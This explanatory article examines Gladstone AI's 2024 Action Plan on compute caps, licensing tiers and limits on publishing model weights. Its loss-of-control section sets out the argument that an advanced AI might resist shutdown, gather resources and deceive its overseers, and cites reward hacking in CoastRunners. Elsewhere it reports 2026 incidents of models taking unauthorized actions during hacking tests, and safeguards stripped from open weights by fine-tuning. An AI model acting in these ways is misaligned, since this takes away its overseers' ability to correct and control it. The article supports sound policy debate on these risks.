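# Gladstone AI's proposals for training-compute caps and restrictions on publishing model weights

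## The report and its case for government intervention

The Action Plan is a report on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) that the company Gladstone AI delivered to the US State Department on 26 February 2024 and released to the public two weeks later. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall wrote it under the main title *Defense in Depth*. By "catastrophic" they mean events up to and including human extinction. Much of the plan concerns government operations, such as new offices, staff training and research funding. Its most disputed measures would directly regulate how companies build and share AI: a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, with licences for training below the limit; a possible ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison among the penalties; and tighter controls on AI chips.

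### Origin and official status

The Harris brothers ran an AI start-up before they turned to policy. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had persuaded them that larger models would keep becoming more capable and that this was already well under way. They left their company, began briefing defence and security officials, and founded Gladstone with Beall, a former Defense Department official. TIME, in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, reported that officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but thought another department should deal with them. In late 2021 the brothers found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited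 bids for a report to help it decide whether to take on AI risks as well. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000.

The work took thirteen months. Harris and colleagues spoke with more than 200 people in the US, British and Canadian governments, at cloud providers and AI safety organizations, and at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that build the most advanced general-purpose systems. Jeremie Harris said in an interview, GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, that the team had sought out sceptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers. He said it had also held workshops where weapons experts from across the US government tried to find faults in its analysis and recommendations. A companion document, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023), went to the department in November 2023 and contains much of the technical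 background.

The plan is not US policy. Its first page states that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the government, and a department official repeated this to CNN in March 2024. Three months later, the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, and that people in the field disagree about how serious and urgent the risk is. Most headlines called the plan "government-commissioned", which means only that the government paid for it. The authors were not neutral about what should happen next either. Beall left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising committee that launched the day the plan came out.

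### Training compute, weights and open models

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gives the model passages of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One chip performing a million billion operations every second would take more than 600 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

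Regulators are interested in compute because it is measurable and has correlated with capability. According to the companion survey by Harris and colleagues, models trained with more compute and data were consistently more capable, and the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year.

Training produces a model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour, and this can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called "open-weight", or "open-access" in the Action Plan.

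### The argument for acting early

Harris and colleagues warn that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that AI could escape its makers' control. They say that competition between labs and the irreversible spread of the technology make both dangers more likely. They conclude that government has to act before the evidence is complete.

Weaponization covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass disinformation and swarms of robots. The worry is that a model could supply skill that attackers now have to recruit or learn. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quotes Gladstone's example of a one-line typed command to bring down the North American electric grid. No system could do this in 2024, and Gladstone's claim was about later generations. In the companion survey, Harris and colleagues reported concerns among lab researchers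 that systems developed in the following 12 to 36 months might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks or help design biological weapons.

The case for loss of control is more theoretical. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and the model may learn a different goal from the one they intended. The survey's example is an OpenAI program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle and hit the same targets because this scored more than finishing the race. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system could also learn a goal slightly different from the intended one. Whatever the goal, the system would achieve less of it if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. For similar reasons, it would have grounds to gather resources and deceive the people watching it. The authors expect the danger to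 become acute with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains.

Krietzberg, who read the full plan for the news site TheStreet, reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that it admits there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. The plan relies instead on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Some more direct evidence has appeared since. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating incidents in which their models, during tests of hacking ability, took unauthorized actions that caused or could have caused real-world harm. These cases show that capable models sometimes exceed their instructions, but they fall far short of a system that nobody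 can shut down.

Krietzberg also reported the broader objection that the whole plan rests on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts thought impossible. This objection is much stronger against the loss-of-control argument than against the weaponization argument, since a criminal or a hostile state needs a model that is good at one dangerous task, not one that outperforms humans at everything.

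The plan argues that competition discourages labs from dealing with both dangers themselves, though in principle they could. The first company to reach AGI can expect most of the profit, so each lab gains by moving fast and gains little from safety work that earns no money. A manager who would gladly slow down if every lab did has no reason to do it alone. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that many lab executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach. He saw this as an opening for government, because a rule that binds every lab removes the penalty for caution. The plan also warns of a second race, between states, in which countries hurry to build their own advanced AI much as they once did nuclear weapons.

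Later evidence on the race is mixed. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported on grades that seven outside reviewers gave nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, and the reviewers judged the companies' existing measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. However, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and weak safety work alone does not prove that competition is the cause. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their 2026 incidents. This counts against the bleakest version of the argument, since it shows that rivals can stop, at least after something has gone wrong.

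Proliferation, the spread of models, chips and know-how, increases both dangers because more people can misuse a model and more developers can lose control of one. Models can spread through theft and sale as well as open release. In the 2023 survey, Harris and colleagues estimated that adapting an acquired model for weaponization would cost hundreds of dollars, and found that the best open models in some cases trailed the best private ones by less than a year. Once copies are on thousands of private machines, they cannot be recalled. "You just take the damage," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat. In the same interview, he granted that open models benefit safety research, but argued that the risks outweigh the benefits as models grow stronger.

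Gladstone AI therefore calls for early action, arguing that AI is advancing so fast that an ordinary policy process could finish after the event it was meant to prevent. It also considers testing an unreliable source of warning. According to the plan, as quoted by TIME in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot confirm their absence, and developers who know the questions beforehand can tune a model to pass. One source with direct knowledge of an unnamed lab believed that the lab was doing this.

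This argument rests on irreversibility, since a government can relax a rule that proves too strict but nobody can withdraw published weights or undo a catastrophe. It has force, but strict rules can also do lasting harm when research moves abroad, firms close, and agencies are slow to give up powers. Gladstone concedes part of this. The executive summary warns that excessive regulation may harm innovation and that some of the recommendations may be flawed, and Egan reported that Gladstone acknowledged regulation could "prove harmful" if AGI arrives later than expected. The case therefore depends heavily on how likely the dangers are and how soon they might come, and Gladstone relied on what people inside the labs had told it to judge both.

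### The interviews and their critics

Gladstone collected alarming accounts from staff at AI labs. One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow its work. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, which the lab thought might be near. Many technical staff privately judged that their lab's security would not stop a skilled, persistent attacker from stealing a model. As an example of poor security, Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times about researchers working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks. His brother said that a security official at one lab had ruled out Chinese theft because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared in public rankings. This reasoning was poor, because a competent thief would be unlikely to reveal a stolen model. Still, these accounts are anecdotes about unnamed companies. Google DeepMind replied that it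 takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, shares many of the concerns raised in the report. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), he mostly accepted its picture of the labs, but said that he had already believed it and that the report failed to make a case that would persuade an informed sceptic. A few striking quotations from some 200 conversations could come from the few most worried people. He wanted statistics, such as the share of those asked who thought their lab was unprepared.

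The way the team gathered the accounts supports his complaint. Jeremie Harris described the project to TIME as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Such a channel can bring out serious concerns, particularly where people could lose influence by speaking openly, but it does not reliably show how common those concerns are. Edouard Harris has said that the team went looking for reasons to change its mind, which may well be true but does not make the sample representative.

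The only numerical evidence is weaker still. Gladstone asked researchers at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and got answers from 4% to 20%. The plan describes these estimates as informal and probably biased. According to Krietzberg, one of the Harris brothers later wrote that only five to ten people had answered. The question is also vague. According to Edouard Harris's summary, which Mowshowitz reproduced, it was about the chance of ending up "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome during the year, so an uneventful 2024 would not prove the answers wrong.

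A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Neither the survey nor the letter shows that Gladstone's sources described their labs accurately in 2023, but together they make it hard to dismiss those sources' worries as the views of a few malcontents.

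Others doubted the report's premise more than its sample. David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg in March 2024 that the report contained "a lot of hype" along with real threats. He thought AGI was a long way off because models still made things up, and he also wanted attention paid to harms such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes. He liked the proposal to secure the AI supply chain and saw good ideas in the plan's broad programme, but he expected the regulation to be among the hardest anyone had tried to write and was pessimistic that government could control AI at all. His position suggests that one can accept much of the programme without accepting the forecast behind it, though this is harder for the most drastic measures.

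### The five lines of effort

The programme has five parts, which Harris and colleagues call lines of effort. The executive branch would begin with interim safeguards over one to three years, including an observatory to track AI development, a task force and controls on the supply chain. At the same time, the government would train officials, plan for emergencies, and fund research into AI safety and technical standards. Congress would then create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), and make developers liable under civil and criminal law. The last part would establish the safeguards in international law, with an international agency to verify compliance and an agreement among allies to control the supply chain.

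The fourth line of effort covers the limit and licences for training compute, which FAISA would handle, and the criminal penalties. Chip controls appear in the first line as an interim measure and in the fifth as a permanent arrangement with allies. Restrictions on publishing weights are harder to place, because penalties would need the fourth line's legislation, but Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that controls on open release were part of the early effort to stabilize the situation.

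The public executive summary gives little detail about these proposals. It includes no figure in FLOP and proposes no explicit ban on publishing weights, although it does say that open-access models make the technology especially prone to spread. The closest it comes to a compute threshold is an example of rules under which an actor starting from scratch would need 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4. The more specific proposals became known through TIME, which obtained the full 247-page report before publication, and through readers of the longer text such as Mowshowitz. According to TIME, the report recommends that Congress outlaw training above a compute level chosen by a new agency, and it offers a ceiling just above GPT-4 only as an example. It is less firm about publishing weights, asking the authorities to "urgently" consider a ban.

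## Limits and licences for training compute

A rule based on training compute can take three forms. A reporting threshold requires a developer to give the government or the public certain information once a training run exceeds a given number of FLOP. A licensing threshold forbids runs above a set size unless the developer has permission. A compute cap forbids runs above a set size altogether. The Action Plan combines licensing with a cap, which goes well beyond the reporting and safety duties that the European Union and California have adopted.

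### The four tiers

Mowshowitz, in his 2024 review of the full plan, described an example scheme that sorts models into four tiers, mainly by training compute.

| Tier | Training compute | Treatment | Models in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | No benchmark test required | Small models |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer must check the model's MMLU score | Mid-sized models |
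| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Government approval, with safety and security conditions | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Not permitted | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The 70% rule would move a model into Tier 3 if it turned out more capable than its compute suggested. Approval in Tier 3 would come with conditions on how the developer trains, monitors and deploys the model and guards its weights. Gladstone described a leak of Tier 3 weights as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". It considered Tier 4 models too dangerous to develop for now because their developers might lose control of them.

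GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was trained with somewhat less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts it a little under halfway through Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the Tier 4 threshold. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 for almost a year when Gladstone delivered the plan.

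FAISA would write the detailed rules and issue the licences. Harris and colleagues expect it to choose its own thresholds and revise them as technology changes, based on how much warning the government's emergency planners need. TIME reported that the agency could raise the cap once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities. Developers could also opt into Tier 3 so that compliance would protect them from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless.

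The legislation would also give the government emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it could suspend licences, order a company to take precautions or disable particular abilities, and in the extreme case halt development across the industry. A company could sue for its economic losses if the action later proved unjustified. The worst violations, such as defying an order to stop, would carry criminal penalties. Mowshowitz supported such penalties in principle but worried that another proposed offence, breaching the conditions of a licence, was too vague.

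Gladstone wanted the executive branch to impose similar safeguards under existing law until Congress acted. It named four statutes that might provide the authority, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It conceded that these statutes might not apply, and its fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the leading labs would accept even a pause at 10^26 FLOP without much stronger evidence that they needed one.

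### Examples, not recommendations

Edouard Harris replied to correct the review, writing that every numerical threshold in the plan was an example of how to calculate a consistent set of licensing thresholds, not a recommendation. He wrote that AI was changing too quickly for any specific figure to stay right for the months officials would need to digest the plan. His brother had made a similar point to VentureBeat about the whole programme, saying that its frameworks rest on trends the team expected to last, such as scaling, and leave some details to whoever implements them.

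Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that readers who saw the figures out of context would still treat them as a proposal. He also thought that reading was partly right, since people tend to pick examples close to what they would actually choose.

The cap just above GPT-4 that TIME described does not match the tiers. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would be below the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10^25. Harris praised TIME for calling the figure an example, but he referred to it as the Tier 3 threshold, although TIME's sentence was about the ban. Gladstone may have used a lower estimate for GPT-4, or TIME may have described a different threshold. A cap just above GPT-4 would have kept frontier training compute at its early 2024 level, while a cap at 10^25 would have reduced it.

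### The 18-month breakout timeline

Gladstone would set the compute limits based on the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current state of the art. A long breakout timeline gives the government time to notice and respond. The plan's 18-month example for GPT-4 uses worst-case assumptions.

Training a model with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over eighteen months would take roughly 1,100 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of the period. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so the chips would together need to perform about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Each H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision normally used for training, but real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, uses a rule of thumb of 10^21 FLOP per H100 per month, which gives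 almost the same result.

That is a small cluster by industry standards. Meta planned to have about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, enough in principle to repeat GPT-4's training in under two days.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent by a factor of ten, the actor could train one on the same 1,100 chips in less than two months. To restore the 18-month delay, the government would have to limit the actor to about 110 chips. Gladstone's worst-case assumptions would presumably allow for some such progress, so its own limits would be stricter than this calculation suggests.

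Rahman, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in a little over two years, though the margin of error runs from about 17 months to nearly four years. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a similar estimate of threefold improvement a year.

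Efficiency gains also weaken a fixed cap. If efficiency had tripled every year since February 2024, a developer in December 2026 could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, ten times GPT-4's compute. To hold capability constant, FAISA would have had to lower the cap to roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which was in Tier 2 of the original example. Few regulators would find it easy to outlaw training runs that they had recently allowed without a licence.

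Gladstone acknowledged in its plan, as quoted by TIME, that improving algorithms could eventually make it "impractical" to limit proliferation through compute at all, and it raised the possibility of restricting the publication of efficiency research. A cap can still delay advances at the frontier, because developers with better algorithms can also get more from a larger training run. Rahman and colleagues attributed more of the overall improvement in language models to increased compute than to better algorithms. The delay is shorter for a capability that someone has already demonstrated and that others only need to reproduce with less compute.

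### What a cap is meant to achieve

The cap is meant to slow the race between labs by applying to all of them at once. According to TIME, Harris and colleagues also thought it might slow the chip industry's development of faster hardware. Safety researchers would have more time, and the agency could allow larger training runs as their results came in.

Labs under a compute cap would still compete over algorithms, data and products, so the cap would slow the race only as far as the race depends on larger training runs. It is also unclear what evidence would justify raising the cap. An agency that shared Gladstone's doubts about testing might never find a good enough reason to raise it, in which case a limit meant to be temporary would become permanent by default.

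### Where to draw the line

Mowshowitz liked the structure of the scheme but disagreed with its compute thresholds. He would start Tier 2 at 10^24 FLOP and require developers to protect weights starting at 10^25 at the lowest, though he thought 10^26 was more practical. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for a ban, and 10^28 more likely. He argued that GPT-4-level models were going to become widely available, and he saw no practical way to prevent this for long. He also argued that banning them would take the industry backwards without strong enough evidence to justify it.

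Developers have since trained many models above the plan's example threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that used at least that much training compute, and 22 more that might have. Its list runs only to about mid-2025, so the true number is higher now. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A ban at 10^25 FLOP today would cover many ordinary commercial products.

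Other advocates of a cap disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds bans starting at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) offers 10^27 as an example, with registration of runs above 10^25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, chooses 10^24, which is stricter than Gladstone's example, because better algorithms allow capable models to be trained with less compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art in August 2025 with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, and they use compute as a substitute.

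These figures depend on how much risk the proposer will accept, how soon they expect dangerous systems, and what seems politically possible, rather than on a measurement of danger. Harris was right not to present his figure as the answer, but a legislature would still have to choose a number or authorize an agency to choose one.

### Competitiveness and regulatory failure

A cap that applies only in the United States might move AI development abroad. In Mowshowitz's summary, Gladstone answers that the rules would leave most American AI companies alone, and that it is fair for a company to lose some of its lead if it gained that lead by ignoring risks to everyone else. Gladstone adds that stronger security would help American firms by making it harder for foreign rivals to steal their work.

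The security argument is persuasive, but it supports licensing rather than a cap, because a government can require good security without limiting the size of the model. Mowshowitz thought that the example thresholds would "gravely harm American competitiveness", with most of the work going to Britain and other friendly countries and comparatively little to China. He expected little harm at his own, higher thresholds. American developers could have legally matched DeepSeek-V3 under a 10^25 cap, which suggests that a cap would do less harm than its critics fear. But the cap would also have protected less, because a foreign developer reached the frontier with so little compute.

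Gladstone's long-term solution is to extend the limits to other countries by treaty. Mowshowitz pointed out that the plan does not explain why China would agree or how the system would work if it refused.

He also criticized Gladstone for leaving out what he considered the best argument against regulation, that governments are bad at it. Interest groups rewrite bills, agencies apply them in ways nobody intended, and large companies use the rules against smaller rivals. He still favoured acting. If powerful models spread freely, he argued, a government that later wanted to contain them would have to police every computer that could run or fine-tune one, which would be far more intrusive than supervising a few large training runs.

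This reply works only if the government can supervise those runs competently, and the necessary tools are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU's rules nor the 2023 US executive order on AI had established an independent technical way to check that developers report their training compute accurately. Developers could also stay under a threshold by splitting a run across several sites or by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

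### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics argue that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what the resulting model can do. In a 2026 article, the law firm Cravath points to designs such as "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and concludes that models trained with less compute can pose similar risks to models trained with more.

Developers have also changed how they divide training compute. Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, used to take almost all of it, but labs now follow pretraining with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to limited resources and expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Capability is therefore still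 linked to training compute, but less closely than before.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that every legal line is somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the thresholds to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which people keep even though driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute most useful as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

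This argument defends reporting and licensing well but a cap poorly. If a harmless model crosses a reporting or licensing threshold, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and tests, whereas a cap bars anyone from building the model, so no later examination can correct the mistake. Gladstone's MMLU rule helps catch capable models below the compute threshold but does not exempt safe models above the cap.

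Another approach is to regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to a few large developers, identified by something like their spending on AI research. A company would then remain covered if its training methods changed, and the rules could cover its security and internal use of AI as well as the models it sells. Spending, like compute, is an imperfect proxy for risk, and a small company that built something dangerous cheaply would escape the rules. But that weakness is easier to accept in a system of transparency and oversight than in a ban.

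In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would compare their models by pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles Gladstone's idea of raising the cap as safety improves, except that it would be voluntary. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve, so a more efficient developer reaches the limit sooner.

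The data that OpenAI released with the proposal suggest that the problem with fixed compute limits may be getting worse. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so these figures alone don't show how much of the change came from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who thinks efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration and therefore prefers loss to compute as a measure.

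Loss is an imperfect measure too, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to push reinforcement learning harder, despite the alignment problems it creates, and to spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A cap on total compute would count reinforcement learning too, but labs would still have the same incentive to look for more efficient methods.

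### Political prospects and current law

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME in March 2024 that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a cap. The government's policy was to attach transparency and other requirements to compute thresholds, and Allen expected no change without an outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, Allen would probably have called a reporting threshold very unlikely too.

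Proposals for licensing followed. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a draft bill for a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, the same name Gladstone had given its proposed agency. The agency would have required permits for the more powerful systems. That December a group of senators introduced S.5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP.

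Governments have adopted much milder rules based on training compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the figure at which Gladstone's example would have banned training. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell the model.

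California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, but they do not need a licence. The law therefore combines a compute threshold with the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act bans training above any level of compute.

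Federal policy has also turned towards testing what models can do. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that criticises the order for letting the same authority set the standards and verify the results, with no outside check. Anthropic went further in June 2026 and proposed government testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. If the government could block a model that failed, this would resemble Gladstone's licensing system, except that the decision would depend on the model's behaviour instead of its training compute.

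## Restrictions on publishing model weights and algorithmic research

Limits on training compute do not stop a developer from giving away a model it trained legally. Gladstone therefore also wanted to restrict publishing the weights of powerful models, and it raised the idea of restricting research that makes training more efficient.

### The proposal and its penalties

According to TIME, the Action Plan says authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, with possible jail time for offenders. The authors expected the idea to be unpopular. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid suggesting such measures.

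Gladstone's licensing rules would prevent many open releases even without an explicit ban. A developer in Tier 3, which starts at 10^24 FLOP in the example scheme, would have to keep its weights secure, which rules out offering them for download. Mowshowitz read the scheme as forbidding open weights in Tier 3, allowing them in Tier 1, and leaving the cutoff to be set somewhere in Tier 2.

Civil liability would also put pressure on open developers. Gladstone proposed a duty of care requiring developers to prevent accidental harm, stop their systems from hacking others, secure their weights and guard against unauthorized use. It argued that under existing law, a victim could not hold the developer of an open model liable when a criminal misused it. Opting into Tier 3 would protect a developer from strict liability only if the developer met the tier's security conditions, so it would have to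 choose between keeping its model closed and paying for harm that others caused with it. Gladstone also wanted Congress to decide who is responsible for accidents and weaponization at every level of the AI supply chain, which could extend liability to companies that host or adapt open models.

The possible jail term for publishing weights is separate from the plan's general criminal penalties, which apply to developers who defy an order to stop or breach a licence. A licensed company that posted its weights online might commit both offences. Only a specific ban on publication would apply to an unlicensed person who reposted them.

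### The argument from irreversibility

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, as even committed defenders of open models accept. A government can still force a closed model offline. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, considers this a mistake that helped Chinese competitors. But no government could have done it if the weights had been on thousands of private computers.

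Gladstone also argues that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached much the same view in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It added that a developer cannot monitor or ban users who run the model on their own machines, or filter their requests. The open models AISI tested seldom refused to help with hacking tasks in the first place.

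A model that looks safe at release may also become more dangerous later, because people can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or run many copies together. R Street gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software from older open models working in parallel. R Street concludes that restricting one model does not stop others from gaining the same capability. The case also supports Gladstone, because developers released those older models before anyone knew what they could do together. However, knowing that the software contained flaws probably made the firms' task easier. Mowshowitz agreed that safety in a closed model is poor evidence of safety in an open one, but he worried much less about a release if a clearly stronger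 model was already open.

Gladstone also considered it unworkable to control how open models are used or distributed, which leaves the decision to publish as the only point of control. Critics reply that society can still obstruct the harmful act itself. Banks can block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix flaws, and firms that make synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders. These defences reduce the harm but take time to build.

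These arguments explain why releasing a dangerous model would be a serious mistake, but not how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Mowshowitz doubted that publishing the weights of GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model in Gladstone's example, would do much harm in 2024, and he expected better open models to make the question irrelevant within a year. His prediction had come true by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its much stronger R1 model.

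NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, examined whether to restrict open model weights in 2024. It looked for evidence of marginal risk, the extra danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and advised the government to gather more and keep the option of restricting some future models. Gladstone wanted to restrict first because a mistaken release can't be undone. NTIA's approach avoids needless restrictions, but it works only if the government finds evidence of the danger before a dangerous model is released.

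### The case for open models

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, read the full Action Plan in 2024 and publicly commented on it. Edouard Harris replied that in most of these comments Brooks had mistaken example thresholds for recommendations. Brooks's broader argument in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) does not depend on where the thresholds are set.

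He accepts that people can misuse and modify open models more easily than closed ones, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw them. He argues that governments should still permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when solid evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If businesses and public services come to need frontier models, keeping those models closed would make everyone dependent on a handful of companies. A hospital with the weights could check a model for hidden faults, adapt it to its own work and run it without sending patient data to the developer. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

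In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues on safety grounds that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it. At present, he says, they need a job at one of a few secretive labs to work at the frontier. David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, writes in Fortune (2026) that the next generation of engineers learns almost nothing from closed systems.

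The worry about dependence is strong, and a ban on publishing would increase that dependence. Brooks's standard of evidence is harder to defend, because the most convincing proof that an open model is dangerous would be a serious attack, and by then nobody could recall the model. He also wrote that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That claim was more plausible in August 2025 than it is now, because AISI has since measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

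As a compromise, Brooks suggests that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record their reasons for going ahead. Officials would then have a warning but no power to stop the release.

### Chinese models and the reach of US law

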